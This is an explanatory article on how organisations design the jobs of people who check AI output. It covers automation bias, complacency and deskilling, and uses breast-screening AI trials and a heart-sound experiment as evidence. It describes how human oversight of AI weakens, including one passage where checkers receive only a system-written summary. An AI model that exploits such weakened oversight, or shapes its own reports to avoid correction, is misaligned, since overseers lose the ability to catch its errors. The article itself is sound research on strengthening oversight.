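# Human checkers of AI work: how organisations can design the job so that people still catch the machine's errors

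## What a person needs in order to catch a machine's error

A human checker's job is to find and correct errors in an automated system's output before they do harm. Examples include a radiologist reading a scan that software has already scored, a pilot watching an autopilot, a programmer reviewing AI-written code, and an insurance employee who signs off on a computer's recommendation. Many organisations treat checkers as their main protection against a faulty machine, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

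The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the checker finds and corrects. It depends on the machine, the person and the task design, meaning the organisation's decisions about who does which part of the work, in what order, and with what information, time, practice and authority. Psychologists and engineers studied these decisions in chemical plants and cockpits long before anyone applied their findings to AI, and much of the current thinking goes back to a 1983 paper.

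### Where the checker stands

An organisation can use a checker in three ways. In approval, nothing takes effect until the checker accepts it. For example, a radiologist signs each report, or an AI coding agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) halts until its user permits the next step. In monitoring, the checker watches the system run and is ready to step in. In an audit, the checker re-examines a sample of finished cases.

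Approval gives a person the chance to stop every error before it does harm, but it requires a decision on every output. Monitoring requires fewer decisions, but the checker has to notice a problem while there is still time to act. An audit can take as long as it needs and its findings can protect later cases, though it usually comes too late for the cases in the sample. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish "real-time" oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight of many outputs together. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's AI-written report, while a system designer looks across many cases for drift, a change in the model's accuracy over time. They add that one person can hold several of these roles.

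*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, describes human oversight slipping from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to receiving a summary afterwards. This happens partly because people stop checking a system that is usually right, and partly because human approval is slow. If a program repairs a security flaw in seconds, an approval step holds up the repair, and somebody will remove that step. Receiving a summary is a weaker check than an audit, because an auditor picks the cases and looks at the raw record, whereas a summary contains whatever the system put into it.

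### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process industries, where operators in a control room supervise a plant that computers largely run. The "ironies" are results directly opposite to what a designer would expect.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) describes designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that they have given little thought to supporting. The operator's two main duties are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

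Taking over from the machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the process swing around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also take over when something is wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual.

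Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry must act without it.

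Bainbridge thought monitoring was the worse of the operator's duties, although it looks easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Operators must also judge whether the control system's decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" because a company buys the system to decide better or faster than they can.

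She concluded from this that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is not feasible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to work by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

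Bainbridge's case is an argument supported by scattered studies, and she measured nothing herself. Some of its steps also apply to AI better than others. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which little happens, so it applies much more to someone monitoring a quiet system than to a radiologist with a new scan every few minutes. Approvers have a different problem, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes as "approval fatigue". Users of AI agents face so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they permit. The paper applies Bainbridge's reasoning to these agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on AI agents is users' own accounts. Bainbridge's point about practice applies best to AI, because a machine that does the routine work also removes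 the practice through which people learned to do it, whatever position the checker holds.

### Automation bias, complacency and deskilling

Three different things can go wrong in the checker. Automation bias means following a machine's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. Automation complacency means watching a machine less closely because it has usually been right. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task without the machine, through lack of practice. (Bainbridge used the word "deskilled" of the job, once it had shrunk to monitoring; later writers mostly mean the person.)

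Suppose software recommends paying an insurance claim, but a letter in the file shows the policy had lapsed. A reviewer showing automation bias reads the letter, assumes the software must have taken it into account, and approves the claim. A complacent reviewer approves it without opening the file. A deskilled reviewer reads the letter carefully but no longer recognises what it means for the claim, and approves it too. The claim is paid in all three cases, and the organisation's records look the same.

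Researchers disagree about how separate automation bias and complacency are. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual work competed with the automated task for attention. Bias appeared as errors of commission, where people acted on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they missed a problem because the machine had not flagged it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separated the two by the kind of machine error. They examined the first failure after a run of correct performance, and treated wrong advice as the trigger for bias and missing advice as the test of complacency, so an error of omission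 counts as complacency. Under either definition, the practical difference for an organisation is whether the checker looked at the evidence at all.

The 2010 review found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but notes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

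Automation bias, complacency and deskilling need different remedies. Against automation bias, the organisation can have checkers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that its answer cannot anchor theirs. Against complacency, it can remove competing tasks, schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs, and plant seeded errors, which are deliberate mistakes placed in the checker's work to measure or train detection. Against deskilling, it can schedule unaided practice, in which checkers do the underlying task without the machine's help to keep or test their skill. Removing competing tasks follows from Parasuraman and Manzey's findings about people doing several tasks at once. The other remedies appear in an inventory that Mitchell and colleagues compiled, mostly from earlier research, which offers them more as candidates than as tested results for AI agents. A remedy for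 one fault would probably not fix another. For example, a deskilled reviewer who records a judgement first may record a wrong one, and a highly skilled reviewer will still miss an error in a file they don't open.

Before choosing a remedy, an organisation has to find out why its checkers miss errors. Testing the same people with and without the machine can help. Those who do well alone but badly with the machine are probably deferring to it or not looking. Poor results in both tests suggest that a person has lost the skill or never learned it. The latter will become more common as people enter a profession in which the machine already does the routine work.

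### The conditions for a catch

Even an alert, skilled checker may be unable to catch a machine's errors. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have causal power over it, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and intend to do the job. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge condition into three parts: the relevant information must be available, and the person must notice it and interpret it correctly. In a checker's daily work, these conditions amount to five requirements.

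**The checker needs to see the case in time.** If software sends a person only the cases it rates as doubtful, the person never sees the errors it made with high confidence. Seeing a case too late can be as bad, such as when the payment has gone out or the patient has gone home.

A checker needs evidence that is independent of the machine. Someone who reads only the machine's summary can judge only whether that summary is coherent. Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who treated an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. The machine's explanations are not enough, because they can be wrong and can bias the reader towards the machine's answer. A second opinion may not be independent either. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a human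 reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material.

**The checker has the skill** to recognise the error in that evidence. A job title is poor proof of that skill, for the reasons Bainbridge gave.

**The checker needs enough time** and must be able to stay attentive during it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind wanders. Checking also takes time from other work. Bainbridge cited a study in which system performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

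**The checker needs permission to overrule the machine**, and the overruling must have an effect. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. Formal permission can also be worth little if using it costs the checker money. A reviewer paid by volume loses money with every objection, which can weaken the intention to do the job, the fourth requirement in Sterz and colleagues' list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops and the psychology of work, adds that meaningful and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely, though it cannot rule out bad ones.

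A checker needs all five conditions at once to catch an error. In a hypothetical case where each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of five). In practice the conditions are surely linked, since a hurried checker also sees less evidence, but an organisation still gains almost nothing by improving one condition while another stays near zero. Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. By that standard, an employer who gives a checker two seconds per case and no real power to object cannot fairly blame the checker for missed errors.

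### Why a low total of errors can hide a weak check

Most organisations judge a checking arrangement by the errors that reach the customer or the patient. This can mislead, because the number of those errors also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If an organisation handles 10,000 cases a month, for example, the number of errors that pass is 10,000 times the machine's error rate times the share of errors that the checker misses.

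| Invented case | Machine error rate | Errors made | Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, strong check | 1% | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| New machine, weak check | 0.2% | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Fault, weak check | 5% | 500 | 30% | 150 | 350 |
| Fault, strong check | 5% | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |

With the new machine, 14 errors a month pass instead of 20. The gain comes entirely from the machine, and a manager who looks only at this total will not see that the checking has got worse. The checker now catches 30 percent of the errors, stopping 6 a month instead of 80. Had the catch rate stayed at 80 percent, only 4 would have passed. If a fault, perhaps a bad software update, then pushes the machine's error rate to 5 percent, 350 errors will pass, where the old standard of checking would have let through 100. A much smaller fault would be enough to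 wipe out the gain, because at the lower catch rate the total is back at 20 once the machine's error rate reaches about 0.29 percent.

The example makes the simplifying assumption that the catch rate stays the same when the fault occurs. People tend to find more of what they look for as its prevalence (how often it occurs among the cases checked) rises, and a sudden increase in errors might make the checker more alert. But the fault may also produce unfamiliar kinds of errors, or more errors than anyone has time to correct.

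Counting the checker's corrections does not solve the problem. Six corrections a month could mean that the machine made six errors and the checker caught them all, or that it made 100 and the checker missed 94. An audit helps only if it is large, because in the second row of the table a random sample of 500 approved cases would contain, on average, less than one error.

Gan and Gan have modelled how an organisation can lose the human skill needed to catch errors without anyone being careless. In their model, people check work using an automated tool that is sometimes unavailable, and the organisation decides how much human practice to pay for. The better the tool, the less extra human skill reduces errors while the tool works, so the organisation has less reason to maintain that skill. In their simulation, the organisation with the weakest tool keeps all its routine work as practice. It detects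 86.8 percent of errors with the tool and 75.0 percent at the moment the tool fails. The organisation with the best tool keeps no practice, and detects 99.3 percent with the tool and 21.5 percent at the moment it fails. Averaged over periods with and without the tool, the organisation with the best tool still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent against 15.0, but during outages it misses more, 41.3 percent against 23.0.

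These percentages come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they are weak evidence about any real hospital or software team. Gan and Gan do prove the direction of the effect under stated conditions. One condition is that human skill adds something even while the tool works. If people mattered only during outages, a better tool would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The observational evidence they cite, including a fall in unaided detection among doctors performing colonoscopies, fits the pattern but does not establish the mechanism.

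An organisation has to measure the catch rate directly, and the most straightforward way is to plant known errors, called seeded errors. If it plants 50, a checker with a catch rate of 80 percent will find about 40 and one with a rate of 30 percent about 15, however rarely the machine errs on its own. The test must also count false alarms, since a checker who rejects everything would otherwise score perfectly. It measures only how well checkers detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Bainbridge also had a reservation about a cruder version of the idea, in which the computer's failure rate is artificially raised, because operators will then stop trusting the computer.

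Gan and Gan combine hits and false alarms in the sensitivity index *d′*, a standard measure from signal detection theory. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In their middle case, people raise false alarms on 5 percent of sound cases. They detect 50.0 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with the tool, so *d′* rises from 1.645 to 2.993. The squares of these values are about 2.71 and 8.96, and the difference, 6.25, is the tool's contribution. The organisation can also calculate the squared *d′* of the tool by itself on the same cases. If that is well above 6.25, people are getting less from the tool than it offers, either because it duplicates what they already know or because they defer to it instead of adding its evidence to their own.

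If such a test shows that a check is weak, the quickest response is to let people raise more false alarms. At the start of an outage in the simulation, the organisation with the best tool detects 21.5 percent of errors if it tolerates false alarms on 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent if it tolerates them on 20 percent. Rebuilding skill is slower. Gan and Gan work through a case in which a team loses a tenth of its skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay at the required level until then, the team has to begin with about 37 percent more skill than it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). If it begins with exactly enough, it falls to 73 percent of the requirement by the fourth period, before the first newly trained people arrive.

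## Breast screening: where in the workflow the radiologist reads

Breast screening relied on one person to catch another's errors long before AI arrived. Screening programmes invite healthy women for regular breast X-rays (mammograms) and find cancer in about six of every thousand. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each examination. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, if both readers find something suspicious, or if they disagree, the case usually goes to consensus or arbitration, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany, at least one head radiologist joins the two readers for this discussion.

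The second reader does not always work independently. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

Readers can miss a cancer, which lowers sensitivity (the share of cancers that screening finds), or raise a false alarm, which lowers specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly clears). Some missed cancers are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within about two years of the last one. Screening programmes can therefore eventually count many of the cancers they missed, while most organisations that check a machine's work have no such count of missed errors.

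Double reading is expensive because radiologists are scarce and nearly all the breasts they look at are healthy. This expense is the main reason screening programmes are interested in AI.

### Three places to put the software

In the first arrangement, AI replaces one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. The software scores the examination, and a score above a set threshold counts as a vote for recall. One radiologist reads the same images separately and does not check the AI's reading. The human checker is the arbitrator (a second radiologist or a panel), who sees a case only when the two readings disagree and then settles it. If the software misses a cancer, the case gets further review only if the radiologist spotted the cancer unprompted.

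A simpler version drops arbitration and recalls every woman whom the software or the radiologist flags, so no human can overrule the software's false alarms before the recall.

In triage, the software's score determines how many people read the examination. Some versions clear low-scoring examinations automatically and send only the rest to radiologists, so no human can catch a cancer among those cleared. Others also recall the women with the highest scores automatically, so radiologists can correct a false alarm only after the woman has come back for tests. A milder version assigns one reader to each examination and a second to the riskiest. A person can then still catch any of the software's errors, but most examinations have only one reader.

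In the last arrangement, the software marks suspicious areas on the image while the radiologist reads, but it has no formal part in the decision. Radiologists see every examination, so they have a chance to catch any error the software makes. However, they see the marks before they have made up their minds, so a wrong mark can mislead them, and they can be falsely reassured when the software fails to mark a suspicious area.

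### What the pooled studies found

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screening examinations. Overall, the arrangements with AI found about as many cancers as ordinary reading (a ratio of 1.01) and recalled about as many women (1.00), but results varied by placement. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no change, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

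| Placement | Cancers found | Recalls | Initial reads by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23% to 50% fewer |
| Triage | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 70% fewer |
| Marks during the read | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

Triage looks best because it saves the most reading and is the only placement with a clear fall in recalls. In most triage studies, it saved at least 44 percent of initial reads. The 19 percent figure comes from an American simulation that cleared only the lowest-scoring examinations. The result for marks comes from two before-and-after studies, one Spanish and one American, and is too imprecise to show whether detection improved.

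Using AI as an independent reader typically halves the radiologists' initial reads, but it can also create more arbitration. In two large simulations, the number of arbitrated cases rose by 270 and 305 percent. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, it fell by 21 percent with AI and one radiologist, who together found slightly more cancers than two radiologists (261 against 250). Two radiologists still read every examination in that study, so it did not test what happens when the second radiologist is actually removed. The either-positive rule increased recalls the most. In one German simulation, they rose from 13.4 to 25.5 percent of women, though this was an upper limit because the simulation left out the consensus discussion.

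Nine of the 13 studies are simulations, in which researchers run the software over old mammograms and combine its results with the decisions that radiologists recorded at the time. If the software flags a woman whom both radiologists had cleared, the researchers often cannot know whether she had cancer or what an arbitrator would have decided, because nobody recalled her. Sossavi and colleagues cite later work in which simulated arbitration underestimated the effect on both detection and recalls. A bigger limitation for an organisation designing a checker's job is that the simulations cannot show whether the radiologists would have read differently had they known that AI would be involved.

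Detection stayed about the same under triage also partly because the studies set their thresholds to preserve the programme's past sensitivity. They show that such a threshold exists for a given set of old images, but a service still has to find one for its own patients and equipment and keep it right over time.

Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem with an AI system made by Google, where several of them work. They first simulated it as the second reader for 115,973 women. Ordinary reads fell by 46.4 percent, but arbitration reads rose by 60.3 percent, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reader time fell by only 32.1 percent, because the calculation counted each arbitration read as five ordinary ones. Together, a human and the AI found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that the two humans had found.

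They then ran the system live at two London services, without letting it affect any woman's care. The AI flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The AI's threshold for flagging came from images taken around 2016, and by 2023 the images or the women had changed enough to make the AI far too sensitive. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent. If the AI's recommendations had counted, arbitrators would have had to review the extra cases until then.

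### MASAI: one reader for most women, two for the riskiest

The only randomised trial among the 13 studies is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), and the meta-analysis had only its interim results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The analysis covers 105,915 women, 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

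The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the software's marks on the image only for scores of 8 to 10. For the riskiest 1 percent of examinations, the rule was to recall the woman unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. This accounts for nearly all of the saving. If 90 women in 100 have one reader and 10 have two, radiologists do 110 reads instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer. In the trial, reading workload fell by 44 percent.

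The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that standard. AI is therefore unlikely to have increased interval cancers by much, but the trial does not establish that it reduced them. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

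Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers that screening found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5 percent. If interval cancers had stayed at the control group's 1.76, sensitivity would still have been about 78 percent. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The position paper's interpretation is more favourable, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

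For a hospital deciding whether to adopt this arrangement, MASAI is good evidence that a person and a machine together can match or beat two people over one screening round. It is much weaker evidence about how often radiologists catch the software's errors, because none of the outcomes in the final analysis measures that. A cancer that the software scored 3 and a radiologist spotted counts the same as one that the software scored 10 and two radiologists confirmed.

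Triage also makes cancer rarer than usual in the low-scoring examinations and more common in those that score 10. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a list with a higher proportion of cancers may shift radiologists' threshold for flagging an image without their noticing. The opposite shift in the low-scoring list would be more worrying, because that list has no second reader.

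MASAI also does not show how readers' skill changes over the years. The trial enrolled women over about 20 months and followed up the women, not the radiologists. The final analysis includes no test of how well the radiologists read without AI, before or after. With 44 percent less reading to do, they would get less practice unless the service gave them more examinations, and any loss of unaided skill could take longer to appear than the trial lasted.

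### PRAIM: radiologists who could choose their software

Germany's PRAIM study is larger than MASAI and closer to everyday practice, but it did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination. Each of the 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use an image viewer with AI or the ordinary one. An examination was in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report from the AI viewer. This put 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group.

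The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist before the radiologist read them. For the most suspicious examinations, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist judged them unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the decision or reject the alert. The safety net reverses the usual roles, because the AI checks the radiologist, and it lets the radiologist form a view before seeing the AI's answer.

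After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The safety net alert appeared for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer, about 12 percent of all the cancers found in the AI group. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

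Radiologists can catch cancers the software missed when they read the examinations it tagged as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if the software had cleared all tagged examinations without a human read, reading work would have fallen by 56.7 percent and recalls would have been 15 percent lower than in the control group. The advantage in detection would have shrunk from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. These results may support automatic clearing, but the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists noticed, and their median reading time for a tagged examination was 16 seconds, against 30 seconds for an untagged one without an alert.

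The control group gives some reason to think that radiologists in the AI group noticed fewer cancers in examinations tagged normal than they could have. The software had computed its tags for the control group as well, and radiologists there found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations it rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, against 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the two groups of women may have differed, so the gap could be due to chance or selection. It would also be expected if a reassuring label makes people look less closely. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the label "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false alarms, and the same bias would presumably make radiologists miss some cancers.

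The radiologists' choice of viewer unexpectedly left the control group with more than its share of suspicious examinations. The tag was visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read all the normal examinations in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because for part of the study the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, as is helpful for difficult cases, and because readers' annotations did not transfer well between programs when a case went to a consensus conference.

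PRAIM's researchers had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported benefit depends on this adjustment. The adjustment held up in several alternative analyses, including a placebo test in which the apparent effect almost disappeared, as it should. Still, MASAI's random assignment is a firmer basis for the claim that AI helps, particularly since some of PRAIM's researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

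The switching also weakened the protection. In the control group, the software scored 3,140 examinations high enough to trigger the safety net, and no radiologist saw an alert for any of them. The two readers surely found cancers in many of these women anyway. But if staff can avoid a check by opening another program, and that program works better for difficult cases, the check will tend to be missing for those cases.

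### When the radiologist sees the first answer

Earlier evidence suggests that a machine's wrong answer can mislead even experienced readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but some of the other 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of expertise were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published the study.

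Experience may still offer some protection. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers. The accuracy of advanced trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same.

An experiment in Strasbourg, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. It used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. A commercial AI system and five radiologists each served as first reader. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases as second readers and made the final decision. They could see the first reader's marks as they read. For each second reader, the researchers randomly chose which cases the AI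 had read first and which a radiologist had. They also randomly chose whether to reveal who the first reader was. All marks looked the same, so the second readers could not easily guess.

The AI on its own had a sensitivity of 83.6 percent, about the same as the human first readers' average of 84.3 percent. It raised many more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5 percent compared with 84.5 percent for the human first readers. Its overall accuracy was 74.0 percent. After the second reading, accuracy was 80.8 percent for cases the AI read first and 85.0 percent for those a radiologist read first.

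Second readers improved sensitivity more when the first reader was a person than when it was the AI. With a human first reader, the final sensitivity was 90.7 percent, about six points above the human first readers' average. With the AI, it was 85.2 percent, less than two points above the AI's own. The second readers mostly removed the AI's false alarms, which raised specificity from 71.5 to 79.5 percent. So although the AI and the human first readers were about equally sensitive, two humans together found more cancers than the AI and a human did.

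The researchers counted results for each breast separately, so 220 women and four second readers gave 1,760 pairs of readings. The counts below combine cases that began with the AI and cases that began with a person.

| First reader's result | Cases | Second reader was right | Second reader was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 found | 32 missed again |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 removed | 201 kept |
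| Flagged a real cancer | 316 | 303 kept | 13 dismissed |
| Correctly cleared the breast | 998 | 943 cleared | 55 new false alarms |

The second readers found 20 (38 percent) of the missed cancers and removed 49 percent of the false alarms. But they also dismissed 13 real cancers, all of which the AI had flagged, and this cancels much of the gain. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain, because the first readers' separate specificity figures imply about 306 false alarms, not 394.

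The second readers found some AI false alarms easier to recognise than others, depending on what the false alarms looked like. They corrected 63 percent of those involving large benign calcifications (chalky deposits), but only 21 percent of those involving benign masses. A service could use such figures to decide which of the AI's marks need a further test or a more specialised reader.

Second readers corrected the first reader more often when they knew whether it was the AI or a colleague. They did so in 84 of 440 readings (19.1 percent), compared with 60 of 440 (13.6 percent) when they did not know. These are shares of all readings, not of the first reader's errors, and they combine AI and human first readers. The experiment therefore supports telling checkers whose work they are checking, but it does not isolate the effect of telling them that the work is by AI. In a model that allowed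 for breast density and the type of first reader, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by 42 percent.

Disclosure did not prevent the second readers from dismissing real cancers. Seven of the 13 dismissals happened when they knew the first reader was the AI, and six when they did not. People who know that a system raises many false alarms may discount its correct ones too. Sossavi and colleagues cite similar evidence from ScreenTrustCAD, where readers in consensus discussions gave less weight to flags from the AI than to those from radiologists.

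The Strasbourg readers readily corrected the AI, whereas those in the 2023 experiment followed it. When the first opinion was wrong, the Strasbourg readers' odds of overturning it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. One plausible reason they were less deferential is that they had received a page on the AI's accuracy and common failures, whereas the earlier experiment began with a run of correct answers. The AI's false alarms were also frequent enough to make its unreliability obvious, and people checking a better system would see fewer such reminders.

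The Strasbourg result is a poor guide to error rates in a real service. Cancer was present in 39 percent of the women, compared with well under 1 percent in ordinary screening, which probably made the readers more alert. There were only four readers, and they lacked the earlier mammograms that radiologists normally have for comparison. The randomised comparisons between AI and human first readers, and between disclosure and concealment, are more trustworthy than the percentages.

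### Choosing a placement in another trade

Suppose a company wants software to check its suppliers' invoices. It can have the software and a clerk check each invoice separately, let the software decide which invoices a clerk sees, or show the clerk what the software has marked. The screening studies suggest several questions to ask before choosing.

The company would need to know which invoices nobody will look at and how it would find an error among them. A missed cancer is often discovered within a few years, but an overpaid supplier may not report the mistake. Because such errors are rare, the company would need to check a very large random sample, or it could concentrate on invoices that scored just below the threshold.

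The company should decide who settles disagreements between the software and the clerk, and count the hours this will take before it counts any savings. In the British simulation, one arbitration took as much work as five ordinary reads. The company also needs someone with the authority to change the threshold soon after launch, when the software may flag far more or far fewer invoices than it did in tests on old data.

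The company could use one of PRAIM's two functions without the other. It might keep an alert that appears after the clerk has approved an invoice, but do without a label that marks the invoice as fine before the clerk reads it.

If staff can choose which invoices go through the tool, the company should ask them why they avoid it, because the reason may be a missing zoom button. It should also tell clerks which entries come from the software and which from a colleague, what mistakes the software typically makes, and which kinds of warning it usually gets right.

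Finally, the British researchers kept a human second reader for examinations that the AI could not process. The company will likewise need clerks with the time and ability to check in full any invoices its software cannot process, and it has to include them in the staffing plan from the start.

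## Heart sounds: doctors checking an AI that was made to fail

The large breast-screening studies tested working software, so they show little about what checkers do when a machine breaks down. In November 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised experiment on this, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Neely (2026) reports its design and main results in *A human in the loop is not a control*.

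In the experiment, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. In the last block of cases, they also mismatched the audio and the visual cues. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58.

An AI with a reliability of 0 gives no right answers, so in the last block a physician could be right only by going against it. The 58 percent is therefore also the physicians' catch rate for that block. This is not unusually low. In the 2023 mammography experiment that gave radiologists some wrong suggestions, very experienced readers rated 45.5 percent of those images correctly and inexperienced readers 19.8 percent, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

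Few of the physicians reported that the system had got worse. Six of the 48 (12.5 percent) volunteered it, and 18 (37.5 percent) said so when the researchers asked them directly. Yet the other 30 must also have corrected many of its answers. Even if the 18 had been right on every case in the last block, the other 30 would have to have been right on about a third of theirs to bring the average to 58 percent. People can evidently overrule a machine repeatedly without concluding that it is broken.

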